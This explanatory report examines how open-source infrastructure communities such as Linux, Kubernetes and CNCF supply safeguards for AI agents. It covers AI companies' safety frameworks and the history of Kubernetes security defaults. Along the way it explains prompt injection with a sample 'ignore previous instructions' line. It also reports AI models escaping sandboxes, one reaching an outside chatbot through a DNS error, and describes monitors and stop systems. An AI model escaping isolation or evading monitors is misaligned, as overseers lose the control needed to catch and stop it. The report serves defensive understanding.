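# How open-source infrastructure communities are taking on responsibility for AI agent safety

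## AI agents, the software they run on, and who maintains it

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, for example by running code or calling an online service. AI companies train the models but have limited control over what happens after a model chooses an action. Most agents run on open-source software, which anyone may read, change and use. This includes the Linux kernel, Kubernetes, and shared protocols that connect agents to tools. Communities of volunteers and company employees maintain this software and are now building limits on agents into it.

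A developer might ask a coding agent running on their company's own machines to fix a failing test. The agent would read the repository (where the project's source code is stored), install a software package the test needs, run the test, and call an outside service to submit the corrected code for review.

### One action, from the model to the kernel

The package installation passes through every layer of this software. It starts as text, because a model produces only text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to execute it. Here the request is a short structured block that names a tool ("run a command") and gives the command.

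The software that picks up this block is the harness. It gives the model its context, offers it tools and executes the actions it requests. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform through which a customer gets the agent. The harness is also the first place where anyone can stop the installation. It may allow only commands on a list, or pause until the developer approves. Its design affects ability as well as safety. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an old model, rose from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test when developers ran it in a loop of repeated attempts.

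If nothing stops the command, the harness passes it to a container. A container is a group of running programs with its own view of files, network and other programs, much as if it had a machine to itself. Designs differ on whether the harness should run in the same container as the code it runs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says the drawback of putting them together is that the agent's code runs beside the customer's credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Anthropic's own hosted service runs the harness elsewhere and puts the code in a separate sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code.

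Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines called a cluster, started the container. The company writes a description of what it wants, including the program, the account it runs under, its memory and its network rules, and Kubernetes starts the container on a machine with room. Kubernetes does not handle the agent's individual commands, but the description, written before the agent installs its package, determines most of what the package can reach.

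Enforcement happens one layer further down, in the Linux kernel, the central program of the operating system, which controls access to the processor, memory, files and network. The installer has to contact a package registry, write files to disk, and perhaps run a bundled script that nobody at the company has read. For each step, it makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call, and the kernel either carries it out or returns an error. Containers on one machine normally share one kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program in one container reach the others and the machine itself.

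Companies run agents on this stack. Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the telecoms group Orange, described one such system in a June 2026 article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the body that hosts Kubernetes. Each of its agents is a separate Kubernetes workload with its own identity and resource limits. He favors this design partly because, when all the agents share one process, a single agent stuck waiting for a model slows down the rest.

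### Why agent-written code counts as untrusted

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. For the coding agent, the planted line could be in the documentation of the package it has just installed. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared this attack with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a model has no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the fragment of text that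 the model predicts. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions found in data, which may lower the attack's success rate, but the agency doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick it into misusing. If nobody can guarantee that a model won't be tricked, it makes sense to limit what it is able to do.

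AI agents would need limits even if no one attacked them. Ibryam (2026) points out in *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents* that in a conventional online service, developers supply the code and define in advance the paths it can take. An agent with command-line access can write a script and run it a moment later, before anyone has reviewed it and with whatever access its environment allows. An ordinary mistake in that script may delete the wrong directory. Liu adds that in long tasks, small errors compound from one action to the next, and an agent may continue after its operator's wishes have changed or after it has reached a point that required approval. Ibryam concludes that the isolation boundary has to hold whatever the model executes.

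Rules in the harness help, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve. One Claude model tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in, so Anthropic's engineers built a workaround into the harness. A kernel rule that forbids a container from opening a certain file does not depend on assumptions about the model's behavior, but it does require that someone wrote the rule correctly and that the kernel has no exploitable flaw.

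Isolation is not enough on its own either. Ibryam notes that a script can stay inside its sandbox and still send proprietary code to an outside address, and that even an approved address can receive material it should not have. He also describes two people who ask the same agent to push a change, one who may alter the repository and one who may only read it. The repository then has to check which of them the agent is acting for. A control layer is any mechanism outside the model that limits, records or reverses what an agent does. A deployment needs several: isolation, network limits, identity, permissions, logging and monitoring, stopping and recovery, and incident reporting.

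### Mechanism, policy and default

A safeguard can exist and still protect few people if users have to turn it on themselves. For example, every major web browser contains code that can keep a website from using the laptop's camera. That code is a mechanism, which makes a restriction possible. A policy, such as "block the camera for this site, allow it for video calls", determines which restriction applies and to whom. The default is what a user gets without changing any setting, and in most browsers the default is to ask. If the makers had shipped the same blocking code with the default set to "allow", most people would have no protection, since few of them ever open the settings page.

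The same software can also have different defaults depending on who supplies it. Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge both build on Chromium, an open-source browser project. Chromium is the upstream project, which writes the code. Chrome and Edge are downstream, which means they package that code and may ship it with other settings. An employer that installs Edge on its laptops can change the settings again. For an agent, the chain might run from the kernel project to a Linux distribution (a company or community that packages Linux for users), then to a cloud provider, and then to the operator who runs the agent. Each can turn a safeguard on or off for everyone further downstream, so saying that a protection is "on by default" means little without specifying whose default it is.

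Berroubache's system at Orange separates the safety rules from the software that evaluates them. One of its agents reviews actions that other agents propose, such as a change to a firewall. His team wrote the rules as code for Open Policy Agent and Kyverno, two open-source policy engines, so that the reviewing agent gets the same verdict every time for the same input. He advises against writing the rules into the agent's instructions instead. The open-source projects supplied the engines, but Orange had to decide what counts as safe.

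### Who can accept code, and who controls the money

An open-source project's maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes. In the Linux kernel they form a hierarchy. The code is divided into subsystems such as networking and memory management, most of which have a designated maintainer, and a developer who wants a change has to persuade the maintainer concerned. Accepted changes move up from one maintainer's copy of the code to the next until Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, merges them into the official version. *How the development process works*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, calls this a "chain of trust". In one release, Torvalds himself picked only 112 of more than 9,500 changes. Others handled a release in his place in 2018, and *Linux kernel project continuity*, also in the kernel documentation, says that if he could no longer do the work, senior developers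 would start discussing a replacement within 72 hours.

Most kernel maintainers have day jobs, and a large or controversial change can take years to be accepted. No board inside the project pays for features or orders them. Companies that want something from the kernel mostly pay their own engineers to write it, and those engineers must then convince a maintainer like anyone else. Code accepted into the kernel may still not reach users. The kernel keeps unfinished drivers (the code that operates hardware) in a "staging" area, and distributors tend to be reluctant to enable them, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

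Kubernetes spreads the same authority over standing special interest groups, or SIGs, which anyone may join and which own and develop parts of the project. Temporary working groups handle questions that cut across SIGs but own no code, so a working group can propose a safeguard for agents, but a SIG has to adopt it. Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files* describes how a change is reviewed and merged. Files in the code's directories list the people responsible. A reviewer other than the author checks the quality of the change, an approver on the list judges whether it fits with the rest of the system, and a program merges it once the automatic tests pass. According to the same document, many reviewers and approvers get too many notifications to answer quickly.

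A Steering Committee of seven elected members sits above the SIGs. Under its charter, Kubernetes delegates all technical responsibilities to the SIGs, while the committee looks after the project's rules and asks CNCF for funds. The current members work for seven different employers, including Google, Red Hat and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, according to Kubernetes.

Funding comes through CNCF, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. The charter that CNCF (2015) adopted at its founding, in its December 2023 version, gives every company in the top membership class a seat on the Governing Board. Companies in each of the two classes below share up to three seats, and four seats go to representatives of the technical community and of organisations that use the software. The board controls the budget and makes no technical decisions beyond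 helping to set the foundation's overall scope. In November 2026 CNCF's *Governing Board* page listed people from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, among others. The board can support security by funding it. CNCF once spent $250,000 on a security audit of Kubernetes, and a speaker at a December 2025 board meeting called the overlap of AI and cloud security "an important investment area", according to minutes published by CNCF (2026).

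An eleven-member Technical Oversight Committee handles foundation-wide technical questions, admits projects and can archive them. The board elects six of its members, organisations that use the software elect two, project maintainers elect one, and the committee elects the remaining two. The membership that CNCF lists for 2026 follows this split. Paying members therefore choose, through the board, a majority of the people who decide which projects CNCF accepts, although the charter allows no more than two committee members from one group of related companies. Each project's maintainers, rather than the committee, manage the project, and CNCF does not let members buy a say in their decisions. A company's most reliable way to influence the code is probably to employ people who have earned maintainer rights.

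The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, works on the security of open-source software in general and is organized similarly. Its board, made up mostly of company representatives, oversees the budget and legal structure, a Technical Advisory Council sets technical strategy, and maintainers run the projects. People can take part in the technical work without being members. The community has more say in choosing the council than it does at CNCF. Of the nine council members OpenSSF lists for 2026, the community elected six and the board appointed three. The newest of these bodies, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), opened in December 2025 to host the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to reach tools and data. At the start, its technical committee consisted of one representative from each of eight top-paying members.

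None of these bodies can make users install anything or keep a safeguard on. CNCF states that organisations which adopt a project directly are responsible for configuring and deploying it. The licences of Linux and Kubernetes let anyone remove a protection from their own copy, and they disclaim any warranty. Maintainers can refuse bad code and change a default in the next release, which affects everyone who upgrades and doesn't override the setting. CNCF can also restrict the use of its trademarks. Its charter allows the board to require a company to pass a certification test before using a project's name, but this doesn't apply to companies that don't use the name.

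AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards they require as their models become more capable. Some of those safeguards have to work outside the model, in the kind of software the coding agent went through to install a package. Whether open-source communities, which have no power to give orders, can supply a given safeguard depends on who wrote it, who decides whether it is on, and who is responsible when it fails.

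## What AI companies' safety frameworks expect of the systems around a model

An AI company with a safety framework decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without help, and tests new models for them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds of this kind in nine of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

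### The safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This requirement already applies to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

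A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law. It contains the plainest statement of a control layer outside the model: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress is outgoing network traffic. The sentence appears in a list of measures against insider threats, next to staff screening and training, so it describes a default that OpenAI sets to protect its own environment. For models already on the market, OpenAI runs its own classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous requests or answers), automated detection, human review and investigations.

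OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user", which assumes that users have controls of their own. At the top tier of that risk, monitoring the model and its written reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out" an escape from human control. Limits that don't depend on such monitoring would then matter most, although OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. OpenAI's framework does not require customers to sandbox an agent, restrict its network or keep logs. OpenAI also does not mention the Linux kernel, Kubernetes or any other open-source project as part of its safeguards.

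OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out four kinds of protection: alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), sandboxing (isolating the model), safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes how the mix changes over three stages. During research, before customers have the model, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once its employees use the model for real work, it relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and later investigation.

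Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Early versions tied each level of capability to a set of mitigations, the AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have the mitigations ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, calls the February 2026 version a substantial update. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and Risk Reports with external review. Notes on the AI Safety Levels are in an appendix.

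Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists concrete safeguards: sandboxing during training and evaluation, review of proposed code changes, sandboxing and blocking classifiers for agents that its staff use, and automated monitoring that reviews activity afterward. Anthropic assesses customers' use separately, and considers catastrophic harm from a misbehaving model less likely there than in its own internal use. However, it rates such harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it did begin with a customer, compared with "likely" for most threats that begin inside the company. This may be partly because Anthropic runs every layer of its internal systems but only some layers of a customer's.

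OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do assume control layers outside the model, but the layers they describe are mostly ones the companies operate themselves. OpenAI is more open about what it expects of others in its proposals to governments. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that the law should require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users "to secure the systems they control".

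### What the industry asks of deployers

In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published a brief called *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It is the most detailed account of what AI companies want from deployers, the organisations that make agents available to users. The brief covers each layer of the agent in turn.

Deployers have little to do at the model layer, where developers train models to resist planted instructions. The Forum warns that failures at this layer are probabilistic and hard to predict.

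Deployers have much more to do in the architecture around the model. The Forum wants them to use "established, deterministic" controls, which give the same result whatever the model writes, such as a sandbox, a limited set of files, and rules on which data can leave. A planted instruction might do little damage in a tight sandbox but leak a company's data if the agent has stored passwords and access to the whole file system. One newer design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If an address came from an untrusted document, for instance, the interpreter could refuse to send anything to it. Classifiers can catch further attacks, but the Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

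The Forum places logging, verification and enforcement in the harness because all of the agent's actions pass through it. Problems can also persist there. If an agent stores a planted instruction in its memory, the instruction can resurface in a later task, long after the original document is gone. Some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because an attacker can get the agent to put stolen data in the address.

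For tools, the Forum describes directories of vetted services. A deployer who wants to use a service outside the directory can test it in a sandbox before giving it real data. Protocols such as MCP let users approve or refuse particular tools, but the Forum says the security of these controls depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone".

Two pieces of advice apply to the whole agent. An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes data theft much harder. For example, an email agent could be limited to approved recipients, though this would make it somewhat less useful. The Forum also recommends human approval before irreversible steps, but concedes that people who click through a stream of requests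 may provide only an "illusion of oversight".

The Forum's recommendations are not binding. It writes that deployers "can draw on" these controls, and keep audit logs "where appropriate". It describes what developers, deployers and users can each do, but only defines the providers of tools and harnesses, in a single sentence. It does not list the people who maintain the kernel or Kubernetes as a group, although the sandboxes and network rules it recommends often run on their software.

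### Seven control functions

Together, these documents call for the software and people around the model to do seven things. The examples below use the coding agent that installs a package to fix a failing test.

| Function | What it does | Example | Who calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Confines the agent's code so that it cannot reach other programs or their files | The package's install script cannot read another team's container | OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum |
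| Network limits | Restricts which outside systems the agent can contact | The agent can reach the package registry and the code repository, and nothing else | OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum |
| Identity | Establishes which agent is acting, and for whom | The repository can tell that this agent is working for one particular developer | Frontier Model Forum |
| Permissions | Determine what that agent may do | The agent may propose a change but not merge it | Frontier Model Forum |
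| Logging and monitoring | Record what the agent does and watch for signs of trouble | Staff get an alert when the agent opens a file of passwords | Anthropic, OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum |
| Stopping and recovery | Halt the agent and undo its changes | An operator ends the job and restores the deleted directory | OpenAI (stopping), Frontier Model Forum (undoing) |
| Incident reporting | Tells authorities, affected people or other operators what went wrong | The company warns the registry that the package contains planted instructions | OpenAI |

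Some of these, such as sandboxes and network rules, existed long before agents, but identity is harder. The Forum points out that common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 assume a program that behaves predictably and acts for one known party, and it lists identity among its open research questions. Permissions pose a related problem because an agent may need different rights at each step of a long task. Granting each right only while the agent needs it is safer, but it interferes with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

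Recovery gets less attention than stopping. The Forum mentions reversible actions only as part of "a possible future state". OpenAI's incident response plan takes in alerts from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Its staff investigate, then work out whether a law or a voluntary commitment requires them to tell anyone outside the company. Under the November document, any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. A deployer that follows the Forum's brief would have logs for an investigation but no advice on whom to inform afterwards.

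How many of the seven an AI company can supply depends on where the agent runs.

### Inside the company

A company has the most power over agents that run on its own computers, and OpenAI used that power repeatedly in 2026. In July, models in one of its cybersecurity tests broke out of isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as reported in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

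The next escape, on September 20, was smaller. An agent working on a search exercise used a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitor detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers.

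OpenAI no longer lets frontier models, its term for the most capable ones, reach the live internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Three barriers now surround each training job. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates the job from the hardware, and a network boundary cuts the group of machines off from the internet. OpenAI then has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The findings listed in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, unexpected paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim its environments are impossible to breach.

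OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to stop research jobs. Each job must request every new piece of output from an inference engine, the software that runs the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, if it finds something serious, sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the engine checks the job's permission and refuses. This takes at most 35 seconds because the engine stores permissions briefly before checking again, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Control Room now covers all research with frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

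The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which took far longer in September. OpenAI has since made the pause automatic when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, which would remove the wait for a human decision in a case like that one. Even then, cutting off a model's output stops the agent from choosing its next action but does not necessarily end a program it has already started. Someone still has to shut down the container or machine running that program.

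Still, this is a hard standard for others to meet. The check sits in the engine, so it works even if the researcher who wrote a job forgot to include a way to stop it. OpenAI could order every team to use the engine, and could accept eleven days without training its best models. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An open-source project could write an equally good stop mechanism, but it could not require operators to connect it.

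OpenAI says it is stricter in research than elsewhere because the models have not finished their safety training, researchers run them in unusually large groups (10,000 agents in one attempt on a mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it.

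A new model is less isolated once OpenAI's employees start using it for work, when it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI tests the model's behavior first, monitors every use that involves tools, and generally requires employees who write code with an agent to use a checker that sends risky actions back to them. OpenAI also describes sandboxing, agent identity and monitoring for long-running agents at the company, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Ordinary businesses need the same functions, but OpenAI can make them a condition of employment.

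### Agents sold through the company's service

An AI company that hosts the whole agent can still supply nearly all seven functions. OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots, each with its own computer. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), it provides a protected workspace, secure sign-ins and a separate check before an agent acts, while customers choose which apps to connect and write their own rules. OpenAI also picks the default. The workspace cannot undo a customer's decision to connect, for example, an email account with ten years of messages.

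Many businesses buy only access to the model and run the rest themselves, as in the coding agent's case. The harness, containers, passwords and network rules are then on the customer's computers. The AI company receives the text sent to the model and can refuse to answer, but it usually cannot tell whether the command the model just produced will run in a locked-down sandbox or on a machine that holds the payroll, and it cannot restore a directory that the agent has deleted. It can still look for patterns. After release, OpenAI uses both agents and human reviewers to investigate suspicious users across several accounts at once, and it offers some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities only to vetted users. 凤凰网 adds that its customer services run on a separate, more centralised system, with its own means of taking a model offline.

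For the rest, AI companies rely on contracts with their customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously, and clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. The policy took effect on November 12. Terms like these can require a customer to add a safeguard, and a company that learns of a violation can end the customer's access. But the customer still has to configure its own Kubernetes cluster, and if it leaves the network open by mistake, the AI company may find out only after something has gone wrong, or not at all.

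### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot see what users ask these copies or refuse their requests, and it has no equivalent of Control Room. It can put conditions in the licence but would have trouble detecting violations. Each copy keeps the model's training against planted instructions, but a user can weaken or remove this protection by retraining the copy.

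The developer therefore has to make its most important safety decision before release. OpenAI's governance framework allows for this to some extent, since the company chooses safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy" and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. After publication, whoever operates a copy of the model is responsible for the seven functions. A hosting company that runs open models for paying customers may take on some of them, since it can keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts. A customer who dislikes those limits can move to another host or to a private machine.

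The operator of such a copy might be a bank with a security department or a student with a rented graphics card. Both can use the same kernel and container software, including every mechanism those projects offer. But the bank can pay people to write policies for its agents, while the student will probably run whatever the project or cloud provider enabled by default.

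## How Kubernetes changed unsafe defaults before agents

Kubernetes maintainers chose most of its defaults before anyone ran AI agents on it. Three of these defaults affect which system calls an agent's code can make, how much control over the machine it can request, and which other systems it can contact. All three were permissive from the start and still are in a new cluster, although the project has since built ways to tighten them.

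A significant change to Kubernetes starts as a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (KEP), a design document that the responsible SIG must approve. The feature usually starts in alpha, switched off by default, and moves through beta to stable over several releases. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run on the same machine, called a node.

### Seccomp: a filter that Kubernetes switched off

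Seccomp is a Linux kernel feature that filters the system calls a program can make. In early 2016 Docker, the software Kubernetes then used to run containers, began applying a standard filter to every container. Kubernetes 1.2 had no setting for adjusting it, so the Kubernetes developers turned the filter off to keep existing applications working, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-135* (2019). From version 1.3, users could request a filter for their own containers. Without a request, a container ran "unconfined", with no filter.

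Jess Frazelle, a Google engineer who had worked on Docker's filter, proposed in May 2017 that Kubernetes adopt its own default filter. Her list of system calls to block included `keyctl`, which reaches the kernel's store of keys, shared by containers on the same machine. In the discussion, preserved as Kubernetes' *seccomp* (2017), a reviewer worried that upgrading might break people's applications and wrote that "changing defaults is hard". Frazelle replied that she had tested every public Dockerfile (a recipe for building a container) before Docker made its change, and that to her surprise the change broke nobody's software. Nobody rejected her proposal, but she ran short of time, and a bot that closes inactive proposals eventually closed it.

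KEP-135 attributes the failure of this and similar attempts to "friction and lack of investment." It proposed only to declare the existing seccomp feature stable, because waiting for a better design would have left the feature's status unresolved. Changing the default was out of scope. Kubernetes declared the feature stable in version 1.19 in 2020.

The next attempt came from Sascha Grunert of Red Hat, which sells a Kubernetes distribution called OpenShift. Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), titled "Seccomp by default", added only an option, SeccompDefault. When an administrator sets it on a node, every container there without its own seccomp setting gets the standard filter. The option was alpha in version 1.22 in 2021, beta in 1.25 in 2022 and stable in 1.27 in 2023. According to the KEP, even in the stable version, "No default profile will be applied unless configured." On the project's tracking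 page, Kubernetes' *Kubelet option to enable seccomp by default*, the developer Akihiro Suda asked about making it "literally" the default. The answer was "unfortunately not", because upgrades could break existing workloads.

Kubernetes therefore took seven years to go from turning the seccomp filter off to offering a stable option for turning it back on. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes widely used configuration checklists, now tells operators to set that option. Tenable's *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true* reproduces the CIS check and explains that Kubernetes otherwise disables the filter that most container software ships with.

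### Pod security: a replacement that permits everything

Kubernetes' ordinary access rules control who may create a pod, but not what privileges the pod may have. Sable (2021) explains in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* that a pod can be a simple web server or a command prompt with full access to the node and all its data. Without a further check, anyone who may create pods can take over the node. If the coding agent were allowed to create pods, anyone who tricked it with a planted instruction could do the same.

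Kubernetes 1.0, released in July 2015, had only an experimental check of this kind. OpenShift already had a better one, SecurityContextConstraints, and its developers and the Kubernetes maintainers spent nine months adapting it for Kubernetes. The result, PodSecurityPolicy, reached users in Kubernetes 1.3 in 2016. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022) describes it as a stripped-down version of OpenShift's control.

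Kubernetes could never turn PodSecurityPolicy on by default, because it rejected every pod until an administrator had written policies. It also had no trial mode to show which applications a policy would block. Few people used it, so developers seldom tested other features against it, and those features often broke when someone turned it on.

In 2020 Kubernetes barred features from staying in beta for more than two releases. PodSecurityPolicy had been in beta for four years. TechTarget's *Kubernetes security project faces reckoning over beta status* reports on the meetings that followed. Mo Khan of Red Hat called the design unworkable and thought it could not be repaired, because Kubernetes promises that its interfaces stay compatible between versions. He wanted to start over. Tabitha Sable, co-chair of SIG Security, did not want a "dead zone" in which users had lost the old control and had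 no good alternative. Version 1.25, released in August 2022, removed PodSecurityPolicy and made its replacement stable.

The replacement, Pod Security Admission, is much simpler. It has three fixed levels: "privileged" allows everything, "baseline" blocks known ways for a pod to gain extra power, and "restricted" follows stricter security practice. An administrator labels a namespace (a named section of the cluster) with a level and chooses whether to reject pods that violate it, log the violations or issue warnings. Logging and warnings let administrators test a level before enforcing it.

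Since version 1.23 the checking software has been on by default, but at the "privileged" level, which blocks nothing. Its designers agree in Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021) that a stricter default would be better for security, but they chose the loose one because their first priority was to get clusters to adopt the feature. They also kept the feature small, partly because of a concern raised in the discussions that a built-in control would become a practical requirement and keep outside policy tools from innovating and gaining users.

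The same KEP outlines a way to make "baseline" the default. Kubernetes would first label the namespaces that already run privileged pods, so that those pods keep working. It would then apply "baseline" to new namespaces, and finally to any remaining namespaces without a label. Administrators could override each step. The plan is listed among optional extensions marked "unresolved", although Sable had written in 2021 that the replacement could "eventually be active by default". A new namespace still accepts any pod unless someone labels it.

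### Network policy: open until someone writes a rule

By default, a pod in a new cluster accepts all incoming connections and can contact any other pod and any outside address the network can reach, according to *Network Policies* in the Kubernetes version 1.36 documentation. An operator can restrict these connections with a network policy, a feature that has been stable since version 1.7 in 2017. Once a policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, the pod can make only the outgoing connections that at least one policy allows. One rule could therefore limit the coding agent to the addresses of the package registry and the code repository.

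Kubernetes leaves enforcement of the rule to a network plugin, which the operator or cloud provider chooses, and some plugins do not support network policies. An earlier edition of Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a rule without such support "will have no effect". In that case, the cluster stores the rule and the operator sees it in the list, but the agent can still connect to anything.

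This division of labor is probably one reason for the open default, since the maintainers cannot guarantee a restriction that other people's software has to enforce. The other reason is likely compatibility, because if an upgrade blocked all traffic that no rule explicitly allowed, web applications could not reach their databases, and every operator would need a complete list of legitimate connections before upgrading. Agent Sandbox, a newer Kubernetes project for running agents, sets a separate network default for the pods it manages.

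### Why maintainers keep permissive defaults

When a stricter default breaks an application, its users complain to the maintainers, even if the application was doing something unwise. A reviewer, mmdriley, described the problem in a comment on Grunert's 2021 change, *Update SeccompDefault KEP upgrade strategy*. The seccomp option covers a whole node, so administrators have to roll it out, but application owners are more likely to know which system calls their software needs. A single application that needs a blocked call can hold up the rollout for the rest. The official advice assumed that administrators could thoroughly test everything on the cluster, including software from outside suppliers. "That doesn't match the reality I've seen," the reviewer wrote, and suggested that Kubernetes at least supply a filter that logs forbidden calls instead of blocking them. Grunert responded by offering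 more documentation.

The failures can be hard to diagnose. KEP-2413 warns that an application may stop with a "permission denied" error, or keep running while some of its features malfunction. Filtering can also slow applications on some kernel versions, which is why the release note proposed for Grunert's *Graduate SeccompDefault feature to stable / GA* mentions reduced performance. Security is also a reason for caution, because administrators who expect upgrades to break things may delay them and miss fixes for known flaws.

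Frazelle's experience at Docker suggests that maintainers may overestimate the damage, at least for a mild filter. She deliberately kept hers mild, so it allowed the system call that attackers used to exploit Dirty COW, a serious kernel flaw, because most Linux programs need that call. Maintainers also hear about a broken application the same day, but hardly anyone reports a missing filter until an attacker has exploited the gap.

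Kubernetes does break compatibility when it gives enough notice. Sable promised users of PodSecurityPolicy that new releases would still support it for at least a year. In March 2026 the maintainers went further and retired Ingress NGINX, a component that routes outside traffic into clusters. It has received no security patches since, as InfoQ's *Kubernetes 1.36 Released* (2026) reports. Introducing a stricter default with similar notice seems feasible but harder, because a removal affects only the people who use the feature, while a new default also affects people who never read the release notes.

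### What distributions and cloud providers changed

Red Hat made the change in its own product. In October 2019, Tsai asked for the filter to be included in OpenShift's standard security settings in *Seccomp profile should be enabled by default* (Tsai, 2019). Paul Weil, who had also reviewed Frazelle's proposal, replied that it would suit most users but might break some workloads unexpectedly. Red Hat closed the request within a week because it considered the issue a matter for the upstream project.

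Red Hat returned to the idea while the upstream option was still in alpha. Grunert filed a Red Hat work ticket, *Enable the RuntimeDefault seccomp profile in OpenShift for all workloads*, with a plan to turn the filter on in OpenShift 4.11. New installations would get the filter from the start. To protect existing customers, a late update to version 4.10 would add a setting that kept the filter off, and customers could remove that setting after upgrading. The plan would work only if every existing customer installed that update before moving to 4.11. Red Hat could require this because it controls OpenShift's upgrade path, whereas the Kubernetes project leaves upgrades to whoever runs the cluster. Red Hat marked the work as done.

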